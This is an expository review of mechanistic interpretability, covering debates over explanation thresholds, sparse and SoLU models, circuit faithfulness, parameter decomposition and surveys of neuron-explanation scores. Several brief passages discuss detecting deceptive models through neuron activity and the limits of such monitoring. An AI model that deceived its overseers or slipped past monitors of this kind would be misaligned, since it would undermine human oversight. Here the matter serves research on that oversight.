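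If he is right, researchers can avoid the 98% threshold by testing explanations only in those places. In Greenblatt's hypothetical example, GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%. The baseline here is zero, so the threshold is 20/50, or 40%. An explanation that solved 40% of the problems would keep 80% of GPT-4's score and two-thirds of its advantage over GPT-3.5. In the invented example with web text, the same 80% kept none of the advantage.

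Such a test has a lower threshold, but it may not be any easier to pass. Greenblatt expected reaching 40% on the programming problems to be hard for much the same reason as reaching 98% on web text, because so much of the model is involved. Shlegeris suggested that Nanda's students pick a task that a large model does vastly better than a small one, explain how the large model does it, and use the explanation to bring the small model 80% of the way to the large one's performance. Nanda considered looking for a circuit that handles hard multiple-choice exam questions. Shlegeris suspected that this would fail, and Greenblatt thought it far harder than anything researchers had yet done. Nanda was more hopeful, but not very, because the factual knowledge involved is probably spread over many MLP layers. Shlegeris also insisted that researchers would have to explain what the relevant components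 do as well as find them.

Nanda's reply also requires researchers to know beforehand where to look. That is possible for abilities people can test, such as programming, but much less so for a behaviour nobody has seen.

The arithmetic doesn't show whether the missing few per cent differs in kind from the rest, and two commenters on the dialogue disagreed about this. Rohin Shah, who was optimistic about interpretability overall, guessed that at a 99% standard the networks themselves are messy. He said existing methods for finding circuits reach that standard only by including so much of the model that the circuit no longer simplifies it. John Wentworth expected the opposite. He thought current methods were primitive and that researchers should keep working on whatever an explanation leaves over until little remains, as other sciences do. A better method that reached 99% with a small circuit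 would support Wentworth. Continued failure would support Shah only gradually, since someone could always propose another method.

### Edge cases and the limits of compression

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives a reason to expect Shah's answer in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if such a short description could capture the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved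 long ago.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation of a model's core features would leave out what matters most for performance and safety. Researchers can compress a model considerably by identifying those features, but this loses the long tail of edge cases where the right decision isn't obvious. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle these cases, because no simple rule gives the right answer in them, and many of the risks arise there too. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite Bob Rehder, a psychologist at New York University, for the point that people who try to explain something look for general patterns and may overlook exceptions as a result.

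Hendrycks and Hiscott cite as evidence a DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The researchers spent months identifying components that seemed to carry out one task, but those components did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott infer that other parts of the model must also be involved. The result fits their argument, but it would also have occurred if the researchers had used a poor method or stopped too early.

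The comparison between terabytes and a paragraph only rules out a paragraph that captures the whole model, which few people in the field expect. Nobody can fully describe a large computer program, Olah's point of comparison, in a paragraph either, but engineers can look up the part they need. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to a related claim, that as systems become more complex, faithful explanations of them must too. If so, a full explanation would be very long, but any given piece might still be understandable.

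Parts of a network can also be hard to compress without being strange. No rule predicts a country's capital from its name, so a model that knows 190 capitals has to store something like 190 separate facts. A complete account would be a long list of trivial facts. If most of what short explanations omit is like this, the unexplained parts of a network are laborious to describe but not different in kind. The argument needs edge cases in which many weak considerations combine and no single one decides the answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott give the example of a driver who picks one parking space over the one next to it and often can't say why, because countless small factors contributed. They think that frontier models are complex in a similar way. Their essay doesn't settle the empirical question of how much of a network works like the driver and how much like the list of capitals.

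Nanda's replies to Greenblatt and Shlegeris help only partly here. Clumsy ablation may explain a low score, but it is irrelevant when an explanation omits an edge case. His point about a few crucial places applies if researchers can list the edge cases they care about and study each one. It doesn't apply to edge cases that nobody has anticipated, which may well be the most dangerous.

He also held that an incomplete explanation can be useful, and that the gist of how a model does something may be enough. Oliver Habryka, the fourth participant in the dialogue, gave the example of a model whose neurons associated with deception become active when someone asks it an innocent-looking question. That would be a warning sign, even though the method would miss most deception. Greenblatt answered that a simple classifier trained on the model's activations would do this better, without explaining any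 neurons. Still, a warning sign that misses some cases can be useful, as long as nobody treats its absence as proof of safety.

Nanda was nearly as pessimistic as the critics about that kind of proof. He thought that listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one would need a standard of about 99.9%. By July 2025 he had largely given up on full reverse engineering. Robert Wiblin (2025), who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal", with interpretability as one useful tool among many.

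Hendrycks and Hiscott still want to understand models, but they prefer to start at a higher level, with patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and to use these patterns to monitor and adjust a model's behaviour. Their own argument applies to this approach too, since a single pattern for honesty is also a drastic compression of a very large model and could fail in the exceptional cases.

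## The view that difficulty depends on the unit of analysis and the purpose

A third view attributes difficulty to a mismatch between the network and researchers' tools, whereas the first two attribute it to the component itself. A neuron may seem uninterpretable because it is the wrong unit to study, and a mechanism that nobody can fully describe may still be understood well enough for a particular purpose. Some proponents look for better units and hope eventually to explain everything, while others would settle for explanations that are good enough for a given task.

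### If the mess comes from superposition

If a neuron is confusing because it mixes several simple features, and researchers can find those features, then using the features as the unit of analysis replaces one hard component with several easy ones.

Nanda argued this way in the dialogue that Greenblatt and colleagues published. Even if current models are a mess, he said, the mess might come from superposition in neurons and attention heads, and better concepts and tools might clear it up. One of the sceptics replied that this is coherent but needs a completely different justification from the claim that results so far look promising. For curve detectors, for example, the ordinary unit happened to work, which is not evidence that anyone can find the right unit where the ordinary one fails. Nanda said he would be pretty surprised if sparse autoencoders reached the precision that the sceptics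 wanted.

So both halves of the conditional need separate evidence. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe an alternative to the first half, in which a confusing neuron might represent a single "alien" feature that people find hard to grasp. They thought a mixture was the simpler explanation for a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws, since each of these makes sense separately. That reasoning works for neurons that respond to things people can recognise, but it helps much less with a neuron in which nobody recognises anything.

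### Making neurons compete

Elhage and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, tried to discourage superposition during training. In an ordinary MLP layer, each neuron computes its activation from its own input, whatever its neighbours are doing. They used this function instead:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs to the neurons, and softmax converts it into positive shares that add up to 1, giving larger entries far larger shares. The function then multiplies each input by its share, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that has one neuron to itself, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This pushes training toward giving important features their own neurons.

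On its own, the change seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, made models of up to 50 billion parameters perform about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

To compare interpretability, evaluators looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which kind of model it came from. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that covered at least 80% of the strongest activations. They judged 60 neurons from each model:

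| Model | Neurons judged interpretable, ordinary version | Neurons judged interpretable, SoLU version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

In the largest model, the gain is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues didn't know why it was so much smaller there. They had the impression that its neurons represented more sophisticated concepts, which might take more than two minutes to recognise.

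The most interesting result is that many neurons in the first MLP layer were easy to understand in the new models. The group had worked hard on this layer in ordinary models and understood almost none of its neurons. In the new models, for instance, three neurons respond to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. The change to the models barely reduced their performance, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such layers simply do incomprehensible things.

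But some of the difficulty had probably moved elsewhere. LayerNorm rescales activations, so it can enlarge a faint pattern that SoLU has just shrunk, and spread-out features can still get through. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Many more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. He did this informally and without blinding, but he thought the effect was too large to dismiss. The group suspected that the models contained many other features that were essential to performance and harder to study than in an ordinary network. Someone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm would miss them and might think the layer was fully understood.

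Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the measure as well. It covers only strong activations, and they found that a neuron with one clear meaning when strongly active often has others when weakly active, at least once researchers select for clean strong activations. The pattern in performance holds up better. Performance fell when the network had to avoid superposition and recovered when superposition could return, which is circumstantial evidence for the first half of the conditional. The 60% figure is weak evidence for the second half.

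### Networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the weights instead. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every position in the list of numbers it reads from. The group trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a handful of connections can't easily spread a concept over hundreds of places or take part in hundreds of unrelated jobs.

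The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they pruned the model by searching for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average activation over ordinary training text. At the same task performance, circuits from a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model that predicted code equally well.

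One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. The circuit's parts have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a researcher could perhaps have found it without starting from a task.

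A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model omit the second bracket. The full, unpruned model made that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is evidence at the strongest of the six levels Shi and colleagues distinguish, because the explanation predicted behaviour in cases it was not fitted to.

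Casper's complaint about selection applies here too. The group worked out circuits by hand for only three tasks, which they chose because the tasks seemed simple. Each took about a day's work, and they could describe the third circuit only roughly. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread across several parts that also did other things, though much less than in dense models.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) partly answers this, since it starts from single weights instead of chosen tasks. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have explanations of their own, far more than in dense models, where one weight can contribute differently to many circuits.

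The larger obstacle is computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as a dense model of comparable ability, and they haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They don't expect to train a frontier model this way. They also tried coupling a sparse model to an existing dense one through learned translations between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second attempt, on a different task, had a weaker effect. These experiments are preliminary, but they are the part of the work most relevant to networks people actually use, because without such a link researchers have explained only an easier network that replaces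 the hard one.

### Small circuits that the network does not use

A small, readable circuit explains a network only if the network works that way. In a follow-up posted in 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained sparse models on simple stories and pruned them on three language tasks. The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits, mostly held up, although the advantage was less clear on a task about question marks. The circuits also looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they were unfaithful to how the models worked.

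In one test, the researcher invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 parts that got more than 95% of cases right. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts. The nonsense circuit's larger size is somewhat reassuring, but pruning had produced a behaviour by deleting parts of the model, and a researcher who saw only the result might have written a plausible explanation of it.

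The researcher also compared parts of the circuits with the same parts in the full network. In the "he" or "she" task, the full network uses an attention head that attends to the name. In the pruned version, the head attends equally to every word because pruning removed everything that directs its attention. The pruned version still works because the remaining parts respond strongly only to names. In the question-mark task, one part distinguishes questions from statements after pruning but doesn't do so in the full network.

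The most telling test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", to match the first name. Every example used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs met the target on the original examples. Many of those runs produced circuits that followed only the second rule and gave almost no probability to the right answer when the genders matched.

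LayerNorm is again part of the problem. A pruned circuit may produce only a weak signal for the right answer, which LayerNorm then amplifies. When the researcher fixed LayerNorm's rescaling at its value in the full network, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so fixing the rescaling doesn't fully solve the problem.

These results don't carry over exactly to the OpenAI circuits. The follow-up replaced deleted parts with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. The researcher later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 parts for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The bracket explanation also has independent support, because the full model made the predicted mistake. The 16-fold figure is more open to doubt, because it compares the smallest circuits that pruning can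 find, and nobody knows whether the ratio would hold for a method that finds only circuits the network uses. The researcher blamed the pruning and left open whether training sparse models is a good idea.

### Splitting up the weights

Someone working on parameter decomposition, which looks for better units in the weights of an existing network, replied to the follow-up that they had seen the same problem there. In a large network, one can choose deletions whose effects cancel, and so get almost any result from the few parts that remain. The commenter suggested deleting random subsets of the parts outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary has chosen to do damage, instead of deleting all of those parts at once. If the circuit really is sufficient, none of these deletions should change the result.

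Parameter decomposition builds this requirement into its definition of a good unit. An invented layer with two inputs and two outputs gives the idea:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 1 & 3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 2\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

All four weights on the left take part in everything the layer does, so studying them one at a time is confusing. The two matrices on the right are easier to interpret, because the first responds to what the inputs have in common and the second to the difference between them. When the inputs are equal, say (1, 1), the first matrix produces the whole output, (4, 4). When they are opposite, say (1, −1), the second produces the whole output, (2, −2).

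For a real network, the method has to find the pieces by training. If $P_1, P_2, \ldots$ are the pieces, the objective asks for three things: they should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and only a few should matter on any given input. To enforce the last condition, one can run the network with

$$W' = m_1 P_1 + m_2 P_2 + \cdots$$

where the multiplier $m$ is 1 for each piece that is supposed to matter on this input and anything from 0 to 1 for the others. The output should stay nearly the same whatever those other multipliers are. The commenter's group first chose deletions at random and later had an adversary choose them. The adversary must use one scheme for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could break even a correct decomposition by exploiting random noise in individual cases.

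Gao and colleagues list two such methods from 2025 among the alternatives to their own, and by 2026 the commenter's group was applying parameter decomposition to language models. Parameter decomposition has the advantage over sparse training that it leaves the network unchanged. The risk is that a large model may have no decomposition in which the pieces are simple and only a few matter at once. The method would still return the best compromise it could find, and researchers would have to notice that it was poor. Even if the method succeeded, researchers would still have to explain what each piece does and how the pieces work together. Elhage and colleagues warned that explaining every one of the millions of neurons in a model like GPT-3 would not by itself give people a picture of the whole.

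### Good enough for what?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the previous year it had moved away from the goal of complete reverse engineering. Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain the decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They think a network has some legible structure that accounts for the main factors in its behaviour, but that its performance also depends on a great many rules of thumb, some of them very messy and obscure. In their view, interpretability has succeeded by concentrating on the legible structure and has made little progress on the rest. They are content with strategies that ignore the messy part or limit its effects.

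Nanda and colleagues concede a good deal to the critics here. They accept that the unexplained remainder is different in kind and deny only that anyone has to explain it. They add that the decision didn't depend on this picture, and that much of it came from disappointment with the more ambitious work, including their own. Self-repair still confounds ablation experiments, sparse autoencoders still leave an error that shows no sign of going away, and inherently interpretable models show no sign of becoming efficient enough for frontier use. Meanwhile, the behaviour worth explaining has become more complicated, since models now reason at length, use tools and act over many steps.

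The team also criticised how the field measures progress. They spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by the usual standards. A perfect reconstruction would be wonderful, but they found that nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a given reduction would let anyone do. They now prefer "proxy tasks", objective tests whose results should track progress on a real safety problem. These can still test understanding, such as by predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, and cite a case in which a crude intervention on a model's activations was useful although nobody fully understood what it did.

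If the purpose sets the standard, an explanation can be good enough for one purpose and fail for another. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda gave the example of a language model that researchers had edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, the model gave directions to Rome, which suggests that it stores facts in an organised way and draws on them for related questions. But the edit may have left the old fact in place and added a much stronger one that overrode it. Later work found that if someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model answered "Rome". The loose explanation, that the edit replaced the old fact, is good enough for showing that facts have structure. It would be dangerous for someone who wanted to delete knowledge about biological weapons before releasing a model, because suppressed knowledge is much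 easier to recover than deleted knowledge.

How much the uninterpreted parts matter also depends on the purpose. A method that misses things can still catch some deceptive models, but it can't show that a model contains no deception. Nanda told Wiblin that no field of safety research should be expected to provide that kind of assurance. On this view, the hard components are still hard to interpret, but researchers have stopped asking the question that required interpreting them.

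### Replies from those who want complete understanding

Leo Gao, the first author of the sparse-transformer paper, replied four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He thinks the ambitious programme is far from dead, and points to steady progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. One reason he wants full understanding is that knowing the mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going on. The Eiffel Tower example supports this, because the edited model passed the obvious behavioural tests and the remaining question was about mechanism. However, the follow-up on pruning casts doubt on some of the progress he cites.

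A commenter on Gao's post asked what full understanding of a model would mean. The commenter thought that no one could answer every question about a model unaided, because models inherit much of reality's detail, which is more than a human mind can hold. A weaker standard would give the person a long time to work on each question, so they wouldn't need to hold all the detail in mind at once. This is close to what Olah meant by comparing interpretability to reverse engineering a large program. But the standard can be met only if every part of the network can be understood given enough time, which the critics deny.

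Other objections were about how science works. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories in advance. If researchers have to show a practical result within a few weeks, they may never find the units that would make the hard cases easy. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Nanda and colleagues grant that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to continue with it. But they believe researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so the next person to join would do more good on practical problems. Their argument is about how to divide people between projects, and it would hold even if the ambitious programme eventually succeeded.

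The two camps are closer than the titles of their posts suggest. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a response to both posts, says each gets something important right but also misses something. Nanda and colleagues would welcome a complex reverse-engineering method that verifiably worked on an important task. Because explaining a frontier model across all its training text would be prohibitively expensive, Gao and colleagues suggest coupling a sparse model to it on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusal, though researchers would still have to know beforehand which cases to include.

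## How much difficulty varies between neurons, heads and layers

The three views have different implications for interpretability scores across a network. If the hard components are like the easy ones, scores should decline gradually from the best-explained component to the worst, and better tools should raise most of them. If the hard components differ in kind, a large group should stay near the bottom whatever researchers try. If neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, scores should rise when researchers score something else. A detailed study of one component can't show which view is right, because it gives only one point in the distribution. Surveys that apply one measure to many components are more useful, although a low score may be due to the explainer or the test.

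### Every neuron in GPT-2 XL

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote each description from the 20 texts that most strongly activated the neuron. Each description's score is the correlation between the activations predicted from it and the real ones on ten other texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relationship.

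The explanations' average score was about 0.15. OpenAI said that the vast majority scored poorly and that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. Researchers who later used the published data counted about 1,700 such neurons, or 0.6% of the network. Most of these well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and GPT-4 failed to explain many neurons that were interesting. Scores also fell with depth, and fell steeply in larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

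Nearly all the explanation scores were close to zero, and only a few were high. But OpenAI also found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by humans, and that stronger explainers got higher scores, so some of the low scores were due to the explainer.

Some of the difficulty also came from using neurons as the unit. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) summarises an experiment in which the OpenAI group started from random directions in layer 10 and looked for ones that GPT-4 could explain. They repeatedly generated an explanation for a direction, had a model predict activations from the explanation, and adjusted the direction so that its real activations better matched the predictions. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, and scored higher than about 98.5% of neurons.

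Changing the unit produces a large gain, but the procedure searches for directions that score well, so finding them doesn't show that the model uses them or that a set of them would account for most of what the layer does. A layer could contain a few hundred directions that are easy to describe and still do most of its computation in others.

### What the scores measure

The highest-scoring neurons were less well explained than their scores suggested. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they wrote sentences containing things that fit its description and collected sentences that activated it. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the things that fit its description, and the description covered 50% of the things that activated the neuron. One neuron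 described as responding to days of the week did not respond to "Thursday" in one sentence and was active in another about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

They explain how a wrong description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". The mistake doesn't lower the score unless "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%. EleutherAI, an open research group, makes the related criticism that a description covering the word "stop" in every context can score well even if the component responds to it only in some.

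Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the output in the way their descriptions imply. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, they took a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", gave the neuron the activation it has for a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found little or no sign that it did. The descriptions may be wrong, or the model may store the year across many neurons, so that changing one makes no difference.

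At the lower end of the scale, the layout of the test is a bigger problem. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, re-examined 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. The published files list the five strongly activating texts first. A rule that ignores the explanation, and simply predicts that the neuron is active throughout those five texts and inactive in the rest, scores 0.227. GPT-4's published predictions for the same neurons score 0.160. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, which flatters it a little, but the mathematics shows why it works. The correlation splits into two parts:

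$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{v\hat v}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ measures how well the predictions follow the variation within each text, and $r_{\text{between}}$ measures how well they follow the differences between the texts' averages. $v$ is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between texts, and $\hat v$ is the same share for the predictions. If a rule predicts the same value for every token in a text, $\hat v$ is 1 and the first term is zero. The rule can then score up to $\sqrt{v}$, which averaged 0.288 for these neurons, even if it contains no information about which words the neuron responds to.

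A neuron with a score of 0.2 may therefore be no better explained than one with a score of 0.05. A score of 0.8 is far more than the layout alone would usually give, so the few high-scoring neurons are real successes, though their explanations are less accurate than they looked. The ranking of components may also be more reliable than the scores. Chen compared scores for 49 sparse-autoencoder latents on two sets of texts, one with a cue of this kind and one without. Nearly all the scores were lower without the cue, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. On the set without the cue, the real explanations scored 0.331 with a commercial scoring model and shuffled ones scored 0.013, so the explanations did contain information about what activates the latents.

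### A better explainer for Llama

After a second survey, the low scores in GPT-2 XL seem less likely to be final. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer and larger model. They trained models to write and score descriptions, generated 25 candidates for each neuron, and kept the one with the best score. The process cost less than five cents per neuron.

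A single attempt to describe a neuron can miss a simple pattern, so it matters to try many descriptions. For one neuron in the last layer, "mentions of stability, reliability, or questions about the quality of something" scored 0.08, and tokens with certain capital letters scored 0.28. Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Someone who had seen only the first two descriptions would have counted this neuron as hard to interpret.

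The automated descriptions of 100 randomly chosen neurons scored 0.61 on average. A human expert, who spent about three and a half minutes on each neuron and could revise descriptions after seeing their scores, averaged 0.55. The most common scores were around 0.5 or higher in most layers, whereas in GPT-2 XL they had mostly been near zero.

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because Choi and colleagues also changed the scorer. When an ordinary language model predicted the activations instead of their specially trained one, the same descriptions scored 0.38 on average. They warn that the trained scorer may have learned connections between descriptions and activations that a person wouldn't see. They again tested mostly on texts that activate the neuron strongly, so the scores are poor evidence about weak activations. For example, some neurons with descriptions about the Bible were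 active on texts unrelated to it.

Still, the human and automated scores tended to be high or low on the same neurons. If low scores came only from one language model's weaknesses, the human expert should have done well on many of the neurons where the model failed. The agreement suggests that some neurons are harder to describe in a short phrase. It doesn't show why, because the expert saw the same strongly activating texts as the model and had to meet the same test. Both would score poorly on a neuron with five unrelated meanings, even if each meaning were simple.

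*NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language models to explain polysemantic neurons, but it still scores an explanation by correlating predicted and real activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which deals with sparse-autoencoder latents, adds a score based on how changing a latent affects the model's output. This score picks up latents that other scores miss. If a latent has a clear effect but no obvious trigger, a survey based on activations alone would count it as hard to interpret.

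### Does difficulty rise with depth?

In GPT-2 XL, scores fell from the early layers to the late ones, which fits the idea that networks build simple things first and then combine them into more complicated ones. In Llama, average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again with all three explainers that Choi and colleagues tried, possibly because neurons near the end of the network are close to the choice of the next token, so more of them deal with particular words or fragments, like the "ab" neuron. If this guess is right, depth affects difficulty through what each layer does, and difficulty doesn't rise steadily towards the output.

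Other measures show different patterns across layers. *CE-Bench* (2025) scores sparse-autoencoder latents by how they respond to pairs of contrasting stories, and finds the highest scores in middle layers. *RACE* (2026) scores neurons in Qwen3-4B by how consistently their activity lines up with programming and mathematics tasks. Its high scores are concentrated in the later layers, with relatively few in the middle layers.

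| Model | What researchers scored | Basis of the score | Effect of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Neurons | Predicting activations from a description | Scores fall |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Neurons | Predicting activations from a description | Scores fall until layer 11, then rise |
| BERT | Learned directions | Response to texts written to fit a description | Scores fall |
| Models in *CE-Bench* | Sparse-autoencoder latents | Contrasting stories | Scores peak in middle layers |
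| Qwen3-4B | Neurons | Consistency with a task | High scores concentrate in late layers |

These results don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. A neuron can be consistently active when a model solves mathematics problems even if no one can say what the neuron does. Comparing scores across layers is risky even within a single study. *RACE* warns that a list of the highest-scoring neurons in the whole model would consist mostly of neurons in late layers, partly because such scores increase with depth anyway, so it ranks neurons separately in each layer.

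High scores in early layers should also be read with caution. When Elhage and colleagues studied the first MLP layer of ordinary transformers by hand, they understood almost none of its neurons. An early neuron's activation may depend largely on the current token, which would make the activation fairly easy to predict without clarifying the neuron's role. Only the first two rows of the table use the same kind of unit and nearly the same measure, and their results conflict for the second half of the network.

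### What people can predict about image models

Human tests avoid the problem of a language model giving high scores for reasons nobody can follow. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 1,900 people to judge 767 units (neurons or similar components) from nine image models. Participants saw example images for a unit, either photographs or images generated to strongly activate it, then predicted which of two new images would activate it more. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 50%.

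Thirty people judged each unit. If each gave one answer and the unit's true score were 80%, chance would often move the measured score to 73% or 87%. Modest differences between single units are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but the averages for whole models are much more reliable because each covers about 85 units.

None of the nine models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest design, and the newest seemed harder. Larger models and larger training sets did not make interpretation easier. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the network in which Olah's group found curve detectors. So the best-known early successes came from a network about as easy to interpret as any in the comparison, which is another reason not to treat it as typical.

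Models still differ in how hard they are to interpret when the unit is a sparse autoencoder feature. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers, then tested how well people understood those features. Some participants predicted where in a new image a feature would be active, and others described what it represented. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people. Both tests ranked the models in much the same order. The four foundation models, including CLIP and DINOv3, were consistently harder to interpret than models of the same size trained on labelled images.

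Interpretability did not correlate with the models' performance on other tasks. But with only six models, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.8 to stand out from chance, so a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed. The gap between models of the same size is better evidence, and it suggests that how developers train a model affects how hard its features are to interpret, even when researchers replace neurons with units that should be more suitable.

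### Three attention heads

For attention heads, researchers can use a stricter test than predicting activations. They replace the head with a simplified version that does only what the explanation describes, then measure how much of the head's effect remains. Researchers have done this for only a few heads, so the studies can't show how difficulty is distributed across heads, but they show how much the result depends on the wording of the explanation and the choice of measure.

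Induction heads do badly on this test. Shlegeris guessed 10–20% for strict induction, which predicts "B" after "A" if "B" followed "A" earlier. Another participant in the dialogue published by Greenblatt and colleagues said this agreed with their causal scrubbing results. Causal scrubbing replaces every activation that an explanation treats as irrelevant with one from another text. The figure is an informal recollection about heads in general, and a participant warned that such estimates might be very sensitive to the choice of model.

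The rest of a head's work may still be comprehensible when strict induction scores low. The same discussion lists several variants of induction, in which a head may match a passage longer than one token, choose between "B" and "C" when both have followed "A", or handle words split into tokens in different ways. An explanation that included these variants might score much better, or it might show that the rest of the head's work is something other than induction.

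The head that suppresses repeated words in GPT-2 Small, known as L10H7, is at the other end of the range. The 76.9% figure comes from a version of the head with two simplifications. Its output can only lower the score of the word it attends to, and it can only use the 5% of earlier words that the model is most inclined to predict next. McDougall and colleagues also report what happens under other choices:

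| What they kept of the head | How they measured the effect | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified output, original attention | Change in all predictions | 81.1% |
| Original output, restricted attention | Change in all predictions | 95.2% |
| Both simplifications | Change in all predictions | 76.9% |
| Both simplifications | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Both simplifications | Average size of the change in loss | 45% |
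| Attention recalculated from the explanation | Change in all predictions | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections | Change in all predictions | 61% |

The score falls from 82% to 45% when errors in opposite directions can no longer cancel in the average. L10H7 helps on balance, but it makes predictions worse almost as often as it improves them. Suppose that removing a head raises the loss by 3 on one text and lowers it by 1 on another, for a net effect of 2. With the simplified head, the loss is 1 higher than the original on the first text and 1 lower on the second. The net difference is zero, so the explanation appears to recover 100% of the effect. If the errors can't cancel, they total 2 out of an original 4, and the explanation recovers only 50%. The first figure might be enough for explaining why the head is useful on average, but anyone who wants to predict what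 it will do in a particular case needs the second.

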